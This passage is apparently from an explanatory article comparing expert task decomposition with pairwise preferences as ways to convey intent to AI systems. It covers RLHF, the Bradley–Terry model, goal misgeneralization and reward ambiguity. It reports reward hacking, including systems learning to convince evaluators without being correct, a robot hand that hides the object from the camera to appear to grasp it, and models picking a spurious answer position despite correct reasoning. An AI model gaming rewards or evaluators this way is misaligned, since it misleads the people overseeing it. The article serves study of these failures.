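# Expert task decomposition and pairwise preferences as ways of conveying intent to AI systems

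## What expert decomposition and pairwise preferences are

Expert decomposition and pairwise preferences are two channels through which a person can convey intent to an AI system. In expert decomposition, someone who knows a task well explicitly divides it into parts, such as intermediate goals, concepts, training stages, procedures or criteria. A pairwise preference is a judgment that one of two outputs is better, with no reason given. Intent means what the person wants the system to do, including in situations that training did not cover. Those situations cause much of the trouble because several intentions can fit the same training data equally well.

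### One task, taught two ways

An accountancy firm might want an AI system to draft letters to clients who have missed a tax deadline. A senior adviser could teach the system by breaking the job into parts. She lists subgoals, the intermediate results on the way to a finished letter: establish which return is late, work out the penalty so far, and say what the client must do and by when. She names concepts, the features or skills on which the task depends, such as the difference between a penalty that is certain and one that the tax office may waive. She might also arrange the training as a curriculum, a sequence of lessons that each have their own starting conditions, goal and criterion for moving on, with plain reminders coming before disputed penalties. Finally, she writes criteria for the finished letter, which must state the new deadline and promise nothing about an appeal.

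Or she could instead read two drafts of the same letter and pick the better one. This takes her a few minutes, and she doesn't need to know why she prefers it. But if that draft gives the new deadline in its first line and is also longer and warmer than the other, her choice could reflect a preference for clear deadlines, long letters or warmth. If the drafts with clear deadlines happen to be the longer ones throughout the training data, length is a spurious feature, meaning one that goes with good outputs in training without making them good. Her written criteria leave no such doubt about deadlines, but they cover only what she thought to write down.

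### Policies, rewards and reward models

Much of the research on both channels uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the terms with a thermostat. The thermostat's policy is the rule for what it does in each state, for example "heater on below 70 degrees, otherwise off". A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, here a series of temperatures and on/off commands. A reward function gives each behaviour a score. This thermostat gets one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and none otherwise. Over many attempts, it learns a policy that gets more points.

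The reward function represents intent formally. An engineer can write one for a thermostat in a line, but nobody can write one for a good client letter, so developers train a reward model instead. This is a learned reward function, usually a neural network fit to people's pairwise preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert describes it, developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit the reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The standard version treats an entire answer as a single action and gives it a single score.

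According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of the training that a language model receives after its initial training on text. Developers combine it with training on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and for a time many people equated it with all of this later training.

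### Where the channels come from

The use of task decomposition to build AI systems owes much to *Machine Teaching*, by Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017). Working at Microsoft Research, they separated research that improves the learning algorithm from research that makes the human teacher more productive. They wanted the teachers to be subject experts with no training in machine learning. Such a teacher can select examples, label them, state how labels relate to each other, supply features, or decompose a complex concept into simpler ones. Simard and colleagues ranked decomposition as the highest form of knowledge a teacher provides.

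In one of their examples, someone building a classifier for gardening web pages at first counts pages about botanical gardens as gardening, then later decides against it. If she has given only labels, she must relabel those pages, but if she made "botanical gardens" a sub-concept at the start, she can move it with a single edit. Simard and colleagues add that this saves the teacher time, but the extra labels do not benefit the learning algorithm. They also point out that teachers do not know what program is running in their own heads when they judge an example. If they did, they could write it down and would not need machine learning. Teachers can sometimes infer parts of the program, but this is a skill that is slow to learn, and some people have more of it than others. The paper's case for machine teaching rests largely on an analogy with programming, where engineers take on huge problems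 because they know how to break them into parts.

Learning from demonstration is a related approach. A demonstration is an example of the task done as the person wants it done, such as a letter that the adviser writes herself. The learner may copy the behaviour directly (imitation learning) or try to infer a reward function that explains it (inverse reinforcement learning). A demonstration can show the steps of a task in order without naming them.

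The use of pairwise preferences began in psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone asked how to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. A judge shown the same two specimens twice may choose differently the second time, and Thurstone used this inconsistency as the basis for his unit of measurement. Two specimens are close together on his scale if a judge prefers one of them 55 percent of the time, and far apart if the figure is 99 percent. With enough of these proportions, he could place every specimen on a single scale.

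Two of his conditions still matter. First, the experimenter must specify the attribute that the judges are to compare. Second, many judges' verdicts can be pooled safely only if prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen do not split the group. The question "Which letter is better?" only loosely meets the first condition, because "better" mixes clarity, tone, accuracy and length. If a firm's partners disagree about tone, the second condition is not met.

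Schools later took up comparative judgment, in which teachers pick the better of two pieces of student work instead of giving each an absolute mark. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) reports that the method has gained ground as an alternative to marking by rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Schools have therefore also had to choose between decomposing quality into criteria and simply comparing pieces of work.

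TAMER, an early AI system, learned from people who scored an agent's individual actions. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people choose between short clips of play in Atari games, in work that Lambert treats as the primary reference for RLHF. Language model developers adopted the method from 2019 onwards, commonly using the Bradley–Terry model, a relative of Thurstone's law, to turn choices into scores. Lambert says the method works so well because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He also notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown.

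### How correct feedback can teach the wrong goal

An AI system misgeneralizes when it competently pursues a wrong goal, or uses a wrong criterion, that fitted the training data but fails after a distribution shift. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is ten points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

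The agent had learned something like "go right". Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to rule out "go to the wall", and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Another component of the system, which estimates how promising each situation is, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. So two parts of the system had learned different wrong goals from the same correct rewards.

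*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains why correct rewards were not enough. Training selects a policy by its score on the training data, but two policies can score equally well there and behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces then depends on chance and on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to settle on some solutions before others. So even if every piece of feedback is correct, it may not determine which goal the system learns.

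In one of their cases, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and trained alongside a bot that visited them in the correct order. When the experimenters substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability and usually less harmful.

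The argument also applies to demonstrations. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Given "6 + 2", which has none, the model would ask "What's 6?" The examples were equally consistent with asking only for needed values and with always asking something before answering.

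Many of these cases were designed to fail, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so they show that misgeneralization happens but not how often. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) found that it varies between models, using a counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A about 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent of the answers right, close to guessing. When the training questions had shuffled options, the same model got about 67 percent right. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and selected A anyway. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but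 the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed, so size alone does not explain the difference.

It is also hard to guess which wrong goal a learner will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, matching colour rather than shape, 89 percent of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek coloured shapes and found that shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target. Brown and Young could predict much of this behaviour from the training history, though only in a deliberately simple setting.

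### Misgeneralization and reward hacking

Reward hacking is a different failure, in which a system raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping kinds, one where the scoring rule is flawed and one where the rule is reasonable but the agent exploits a bug or omission in its environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of a flawed signal, an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without making them right more often.

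Langosco and colleagues suggest using the score to tell reward hacking from misgeneralization. Both involve bad behavior, but a system that hacks its reward scores well, while one that has misgeneralized would score badly if anyone applied the original reward in the new situation. For example, the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no points.

Learned reward models make this distinction less clear. Suppose the adviser's choices are all sound, but the reward model fitted to them has learned to reward length. A drafting system that pads its letters will then score highly. This is hacking relative to the reward model, but the reward model has itself misgeneralized from correct preferences. It can also be unclear whether the feedback was correct. InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues considered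 this a possible case of misgeneralization, but the people who compared the model's answers had been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, and may have rewarded such replies.

### Three measures for comparing channels

The first measure is how much a channel reduces reward ambiguity, the range of reward functions that still fit all the feedback given so far. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) list a closely related quality, informativeness, which researchers can sometimes compute as the information a piece of feedback adds to a reward model. They describe pairwise comparison as a very limited way to give feedback. They suggest, based on reasoning rather than measurement, that a remark about a feature may change the reward model more than a verdict on a single step, because the remark applies in more places. They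 also expect comparisons to be among the most consistent forms of feedback, because the judge has so few options.

The second is expert time, which includes mental effort and the scarcity of the knowledge required as well as the minutes spent. A single comparison costs little, but a useful number of them is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000 over six weeks, and buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches. A decomposition takes longer to produce than a single comparison, but the firm may then be able to use it for every letter it sends.

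The third measure is behaviour after a distribution shift, and a channel can do well on the first measure and still fail here. Each extra CoinRun level with the coin at the right-hand end is evidence against some reward functions, such as "stay near the start", but no number of these levels can separate "get the coin" from "go right". In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a situation "distinguishing" when the true goal and its substitute call for different behaviour. They prove that if such situations are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as nearly optimal. They propose finding the situations in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result and training on those. In grid-world tests this made misgeneralization less common but did not eliminate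 it, and the method requires a reward that is correct in those rare situations.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. Similarly, the accountancy firm's system would learn more about length from a modest number of pairs in which the shorter draft has the clear deadline than from thousands in which the longer draft has it. The adviser could also cover this in one written line, "state the deadline, however short the letter". That line helps only if the system has the right grounding, meaning the mapping from what a person says or chooses to the behaviours it refers to.

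## What a pairwise preference tells the learner

A pairwise preference needs very little grounding. The person chooses between two outputs, so her choice already refers to behaviour, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020).

### From a choice to a reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the training loop that language model developers later adapted. An agent acts in a simulator or a game, and the system cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says she cannot compare them, in which case the system drops the pair. The system fits a reward model to all the choices so far. Meanwhile, the agent trains to score well on that reward model, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

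The Bradley–Terry model connects choices to scores. It gives each output a hidden score r, and the probability of a choice depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

A gap of zero gives a probability of 50 percent, a gap of one gives 73 percent and a gap of three gives 95 percent. For a clip, the score is the sum of the rewards at each step.

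Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the model gives draft A of a client letter a 73 percent chance of being preferred to draft B. The loss is 0.31 if the adviser picks A and 1.31 if she picks B, and training moves the scores further in the second case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance that the person had answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

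The formula uses only the difference between the two drafts' scores, so adding 100 points to both doesn't change the result. A score of seven therefore has no meaning by itself, which makes a reward model a poor guide to whether a letter is good enough to send.

### What one comparison rules out

The effect of a comparison is easiest to see when the score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose a letter's score is w₁ for having the deadline in its first line plus w₂ for each page of length. Every candidate reward function is then a point (w₁, w₂) on a plane. The adviser prefers a draft with the early deadline to one that lacks it and is a page shorter. If she judged correctly, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than zero. The line w₁ + w₂ = 0 cuts the plane in half, and the learner can discard the half where the sum is negative.

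With more features the line becomes a hyperplane, and each comparison removes a half-space of candidates. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room, where the reward has separate weights for going on the rug, dirtying it and reaching the goal. A person prefers the path around the rug to the path across it. That removes every reward function on which crossing the rug is good, but it doesn't constrain the weight on reaching the goal, because both paths end there.

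Many candidates are consistent with the adviser's choice. She may care only about deadlines (1, 0) or only about length (0, 1). She may even dislike early deadlines but like length enough to accept one (−1, 2). If she sometimes makes mistakes, the learner should treat the candidates that conflict with her choice as less likely rather than discard them.

### One bit at most

A question with two possible answers carries at most one bit, the information needed to settle an even choice. The amount a comparison reveals about the reward function is the learner's uncertainty about the answer beforehand, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the reward function. The first quantity is at most one bit, and it reaches one only when both answers seem equally likely. The second comes from the judge's own errors. If she is right with probability p, whichever output is better, it equals

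H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A comparison therefore conveys at most 1 − H(p) bits. Singling out one of 1,024 equally likely reward functions takes ten bits, which gives a rough idea of the cost of errors:

| Judge is right | Bits per comparison | Comparisons needed for ten bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 344 |

These are best cases, since they assume that every question splits the remaining candidates evenly.

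Experts can agree much less than 90 percent of the time when the work is hard to judge. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals generated by a language model, and inferred preferences from the scores. Before any discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues 53 percent of the time, close to chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68 percent, but only among judgments they marked as strongly confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because a researcher had misread a proposal.

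Baig et al. also required a clear gap in scores, and obtained 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77 percent. For many pairs, no single colleague outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so the researchers drew the two scores separately, often from different people. On the 50 pairs where one such colleague had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

How many bits the 77 percent agreement represents depends on how accurate the benchmark's labels are. If they are all correct, a judge who matches them 77 percent of the time conveys about 0.22 bits per comparison. But each label comes from one researcher, who also makes mistakes. If the judge and the researcher err independently and equally often, each is right about 87 percent of the time, and the judge conveys about 0.44 bits. At 53 percent agreement, either calculation gives less than 0.05 bits. The 77 percent applies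 only to pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected for being clear.

### Red boxes and large boxes

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a problem that, unlike noise, more data cannot fix. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the robot to pick up the large one. A reward model can fit all these choices perfectly using colour.

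Suppose the learner begins with two equally likely hypotheses, "prefers large" and "prefers red", and both predict the same answer to every question with the same probability p. After n comparisons, the ratio of their probabilities is (p/p)ⁿ, which is still one. Geometrically, each comparison divides the plane of weights for size and redness along the same line, so comparisons after the first rule out nothing more. A reward model will still end up favouring one of the two hypotheses, and its inductive bias determines which. Hwang and colleagues' experiments on this failure appear later, with other cases in which models learn the wrong features.

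If the person is then offered a large blue box and a small red one, the two hypotheses predict opposite choices. If she always chooses according to her preference, one choice shows which hypothesis is correct. If she does so 90 percent of the time, one choice moves the odds from even to nine to one, and a second matching choice moves them to 81 to one. If she may care about both features, choosing the large blue box shows only that size matters more to her than redness does.

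### Choosing which pairs to ask about

In active query selection, the learner chooses the next pair to ask about. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) proposes this because each comparison provides little information, and has a robot ask the questions with the highest expected information. By the subtraction above, a good question has an answer that the learner cannot predict but the person can give reliably. Two nearly identical letters are a poor choice because the adviser would be guessing too. In an older strategy, volume removal, the learner picks the pair whose answer would eliminate the most remaining candidates.

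While both hypotheses remain possible, either method would ask for a comparison with a large blue box rather than another large red one. But the system has to be able to produce that pair, and its reward model has to treat size and colour as separate possibilities. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the choices and asked about the clips on which their predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than asking about clips at random. It could also fail on the boxes, because if all the models have learned colour, they will all predict that the small red box is better, and the system won't ask about that pair.

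The timing of the comparisons also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips could not have shown this behaviour because the agent had not yet developed it.

### Judging what is hard to describe

The main strength of pairwise preferences is that people can judge what they cannot describe. The best-known early demonstration is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Christiano and colleagues taught it to flip, land upright and repeat, using about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background.

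The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that rose with the robot's height and with two other measures of its movement. The robot trained on this function also did backflips, but OpenAI judged them much less elegant. This was an informal comparison on one task, with the researchers themselves as judges, but it is a fair illustration of how someone can recognise a good backflip and struggle to write down what makes it good.

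The method also did well on tasks that already had a reward function. Agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks, though results on Atari games were more mixed. On one robotics task, human feedback did significantly better than artificial feedback based on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to an instruction to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", so part of the improvement came from a criterion stated in words.

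People are also more consistent when they compare than when they score. Christiano and colleagues gave this as their main reason for using comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, supports the claim. Rankings from annotators who compared pairs had correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's consensus, against 0.71 to 0.87 for those who scored items one at a time. The scorers used the scale very differently, with one giving the highest or lowest mark to 10 percent of items and another to 81 percent.

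People can only judge what they can see. In one of OpenAI's tests, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Evaluators couldn't tell the difference until the researchers added visual cues for depth.

### What comparisons can never reveal

Some differences between reward functions can't be detected even with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and several are harmless. One comes from adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ gives every state a number and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel and leave only a term for the starting state. If Φ is the same for all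 starting states, every total shifts by the same amount, so no comparison between full trajectories changes. The best policy doesn't change either, so failing to detect the difference does no harm.

Situations that the training environment cannot produce are more worrying. A reward function can assign them any value without changing any comparison made in that environment. Skalse and colleagues note that if the system moves to an environment with very different reachable states, the learned reward will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias. As in the box problem, a comparison is missing, but here it is impossible to ask for.

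Whether comparisons reveal strength of preference depends on how the judge errs. A judge who never errs reveals only an order, since she picks the better letter every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better. A judge whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model also reveals the size of the gap in reward. If she picks A 73 percent of the time, the gap is about one, and if she picks it 95 percent of the time, the gap is about three. Noisy choices can therefore reveal more about a reward function than perfect ones, but only if each comparison is repeated many times and the noise matches the model exactly.

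Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that real data meet neither requirement. Most datasets contain only one choice for each pair. And people would almost always choose a reply without a spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry would assign the two improvements equal value. In their example, one model corrects a critical medical error, worth 100 points, while another wins on two other prompts by 0.2 points each. The second model has more wins but is much worse. They prove that no algorithm using only such choices can always find the best available model.

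One proposal is to ask annotators how much they would pay to get the option they prefer instead of the other, which reportedly added 6 to 10 percent to the time per comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The test somewhat favors the first model, because only that model was trained on the kind of data being predicted, and the annotators didn't actually pay anything. Still, the result shows that choices alone did not capture what people said about the strength of their preferences.

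### When annotators want different things

Developers usually train one reward model on choices pooled from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard training on such data ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another output.

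They give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 percent of users lose one point each from seeing the information and the other 20 percent gain 20 points each. Including it gains users 3.2 points on average, but it loses four comparisons out of five, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. No algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

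Giving labellers different instructions can have the same effect as using different labellers. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which half the labels favoured the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful reply on 4 percent of these prompts, compared with 25 percent for a model trained on both sets. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging which answers were helpful, so dropping the helpfulness labels was not a solution. Predicting a range of scores for each answer and judging answers by the low end reduced the 25 percent to 13 percent, with only a small loss in accuracy on helpfulness.

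Pooling preferences can also favour an option that nobody strongly wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes three equal-sized groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count.

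The choice of annotators makes a measurable difference. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined a dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers had labelled each pair of answers. The two experts gave different labels half the time. Even where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners on 9 percent of pairs. Both groups' labels produced the same ranking of six language models, but largely because most of the models were far enough apart. Switching groups still moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points. Jha estimates that shifts of this size would change the order of a ranking of ten models spread over the same range 86 percent of the time. Jha also expects the disagreements to affect reward models, which train on individual labels, but did not test this.

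When anonymous annotators split evenly between two outputs, a developer cannot tell why from their choices alone. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that all the annotators may be guessing, half may firmly prefer each output, or everyone may consider the outputs equal and resent having to choose. The developer should respond differently in each case. Asking the same person twice reveals firm disagreement, because people with settled views repeat their answers. Allowing "no preference" as an answer reveals when people consider the outputs equal. Response times may also help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that they can be used to recover the average preference of an anonymous group if everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding.

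## What demonstrations and instructions tell the learner, compared with preferences

A demonstration or an instruction can narrow down what a person wants faster than a comparison can, but the learner has to assume more to interpret it. Jeon and colleagues treat all three, like any other feedback, as reward-rational choices, meaning that the person picks from a set of options and tends to pick those that lead to higher reward.

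### Feedback as a choice from a set

The model needs a set of options C, which may be explicit, like two drafts on a screen, or only implied. It also needs a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the behaviour it refers to. If the reward function is r, the probability that the person picks option c* is

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))), summing over every option c in C

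When an option refers to several behaviours, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best option.

For a comparison, C contains two outputs and ψ changes nothing. With β set to one, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have shown. If she never errs, her trajectory scores at least as high as every alternative, so one demonstration can give the learner as much information as many comparisons. In Jeon and colleagues' rug example, comparing the path around the rug with the path across it showed nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug also shows that reaching the goal is good, since she could have stopped somewhere else. But nobody listed these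 alternatives for her, and if awkward controls kept her from taking a path the learner thinks she rejected, the learner will draw the wrong conclusion.

For an instruction, C contains the things the person might have said, and ψ maps each sentence to the trajectories that fit it. Suppose a robot can stay put, walk around the rug to the goal, or cross the rug to the goal. Reaching the goal earns two points, and crossing the rug loses three points if the person minds and none if she doesn't. "Avoid the rug" fits staying put and walking around, so its average reward is 1 whether or not she minds. "Go to the goal" fits both routes, so its average reward is 0.5 if she minds and 2 if she doesn't. With β = 1, she says "avoid the rug" 62 percent of the time if she minds and 27 percent of the time if she doesn't. If the robot starts with even odds that she minds, hearing "avoid the rug" raises them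 to about 2.3 to one.

A robot that takes "avoid the rug" literally has no reason to walk around the rug rather than stand still. But if the person had wanted it to stand still, she would probably have said so. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic reasoning, and it follows from the formula as long as C includes the sentences she could have said but didn't.

### How much of an instruction concerns the reward

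A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so a pairwise comparison carries at most one bit. An expert who writes an ordered list of five subgoals from a vocabulary of 20, with repeats allowed, chooses among 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible lists, so her list can carry up to 5 × log₂ 20, or about 21.6 bits. A demonstration of ten moves, each in one of four directions, can carry up to 20 bits.

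Only part of this concerns the reward. The accountancy adviser would begin her list with "establish which return is late" whether she cared most about deadlines, length or warmth. That subgoal helps the system write the letter, but it doesn't reduce reward ambiguity. Feedback also can't convey more about the reward function than the learner has left to learn. In the earlier box example, where "prefers large" and "prefers red" are equally likely, the learner has only one bit to gain. One comparison between a large blue box and a small red one can supply that bit, but the list "approach the box, grip it, lift it, carry it, put it down" doesn't help the learner decide between the two preferences.

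Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish instructions, which tell the learner what to do, from descriptions, which tell it what is valuable. In their mushroom-picking example, an instruction names one of nine mushrooms to pick, while a description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2". With six features and five possible values there are 30 descriptions, so each can carry up to 4.9 bits. If all five values seemed equally likely beforehand, a listener who takes the description literally learns 2.3 bits about the reward. The other 2.6 bits identify which feature the speaker chose to mention, and that choice tells the listener something about the reward only if the listener considers why she made it.

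In simulations, instructions worked best when the learner made one choice among mushrooms that the speaker could also see. Descriptions did better as the learner had to make more choices in situations the speaker could not foresee. A description can also cover a hazard the learner has never encountered, such as a poisonous mushroom, whereas a comparison would first require someone to produce an example of it.

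*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) shows more generally that learning from words is no harder than learning from a numerical reward if the words help the learner tell hypotheses apart at least as well as the reward would. It can be easier if the words reveal the best action. The first condition depends largely on grounding, because the learner must know what the words imply about each hypothesis.

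### When the learner misreads the feedback

If the adviser writes "mention any penalty that the tax office may waive" and the system takes this to mean any penalty the client has appealed, it will rule out letters she wants and keep letters she doesn't. A more specific instruction leaves fewer possible reward functions, so a system that misreads a detailed instruction can become confident in a small set that excludes the right one. More instructions won't correct this if the system misreads them in the same way. In their model of the mushroom task, Sumers and colleagues assume that speaker and listener already share the grounding.

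A learner can also trust a person too much. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of assuming too high a value of β. If the person picks an option that is one point worse than the best, the learner gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−β) under the true reward function. This is 37 percent if the learner assumes β is one, but 0.005 percent if it assumes β is ten. With the higher value, the learner treats a small slip as almost conclusive evidence against the true reward function.

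Assuming too low a value of β does less harm, because the learner only stays uncertain for longer. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side, or estimating β separately for each type of feedback by having people give feedback on a task with a known reward. They tested this estimation with seven people in a grid game whose slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway.

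Demonstrations also depend on the person's beliefs about how the world works. Someone who underestimates how slippery the floor is will plan a poor route, but she can still say which of two finished routes she prefers.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues compared the two types of feedback on simulated 25-by-25 grids, using four to collect feedback and four for testing. The reward was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue in each square's colour, and the simulated person never made mistakes. Demonstrations ruled out many reward functions in the first few queries and then added little. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually ruled out more. When the learner could choose which type to ask for, demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons later. Combining them this way produced less regret (the reward lost by acting on the learned reward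 function instead of the true one) than demonstrations alone, and needed fewer queries than comparisons alone.

One likely reason is that a demonstration shows only the best path from a given start. Once the learner can predict the best path between all the available points, further demonstrations teach it nothing new, but it can still learn from a preference between two worse paths.

This order depends on how reliable the person is. Ghosal and colleagues show this with an example that also works for letters. Suppose the adviser cares about exactly one of N qualities, such as length, and the learner doesn't know which one or in which direction. Each quality has two extreme drafts, such as a one-line letter and a ten-page letter for length, and K moderate drafts on each side. The adviser gets the most reward from the extreme draft that suits her taste and somewhat less from the moderate drafts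 on the same side.

When she demonstrates, she chooses from all the drafts. An extreme draft is the most informative to the learner, but suppose there are K moderate drafts for each extreme one. If she chooses nearly at random, she picks an extreme draft only once in every K + 1 attempts, or 20 percent of the time when K is 4. Asking her to compare the one-line and ten-page letters removes the moderate options, but her answer is uninformative if she doesn't care about length. With N qualities to ask about, the learner at first has only a one-in-N chance of choosing the right one.

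When N is one, the learner always gets more information from comparisons than from demonstrations. With more qualities, which is more informative can depend on β, and in the case Ghosal and colleagues plotted, demonstrations became more informative at a β of around one. In their grid simulations, comparisons were also more informative when people were unreliable, and demonstrations when they were reliable. So starting with demonstrations makes sense if the expert can demonstrate the task well, but not every expert who can judge the task well can do that.

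### Unlimited feedback from one environment

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extended the analysis to corrections, in which the teacher improves the robot's path, and emergency stops. Their teacher never makes mistakes, so each piece of feedback becomes one or more inequalities of the form

w · [Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)] ≥ 0

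Here w is the list of reward weights, ξ⁺ and ξ⁻ are the better and worse trajectories, and Φ adds up each feature along a trajectory, giving less weight to later steps. The weights that satisfy every inequality form the feasible reward region, whose volume measures reward ambiguity.

With five queries of each type in a small gridworld, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. Each demonstration supplies an inequality for every other action the teacher could have taken at each step, while the other types supply one inequality per query. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

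Larian and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the region left by comparisons lies strictly inside the region left by each of the other types. The proofs treat the other types as restricted comparisons:

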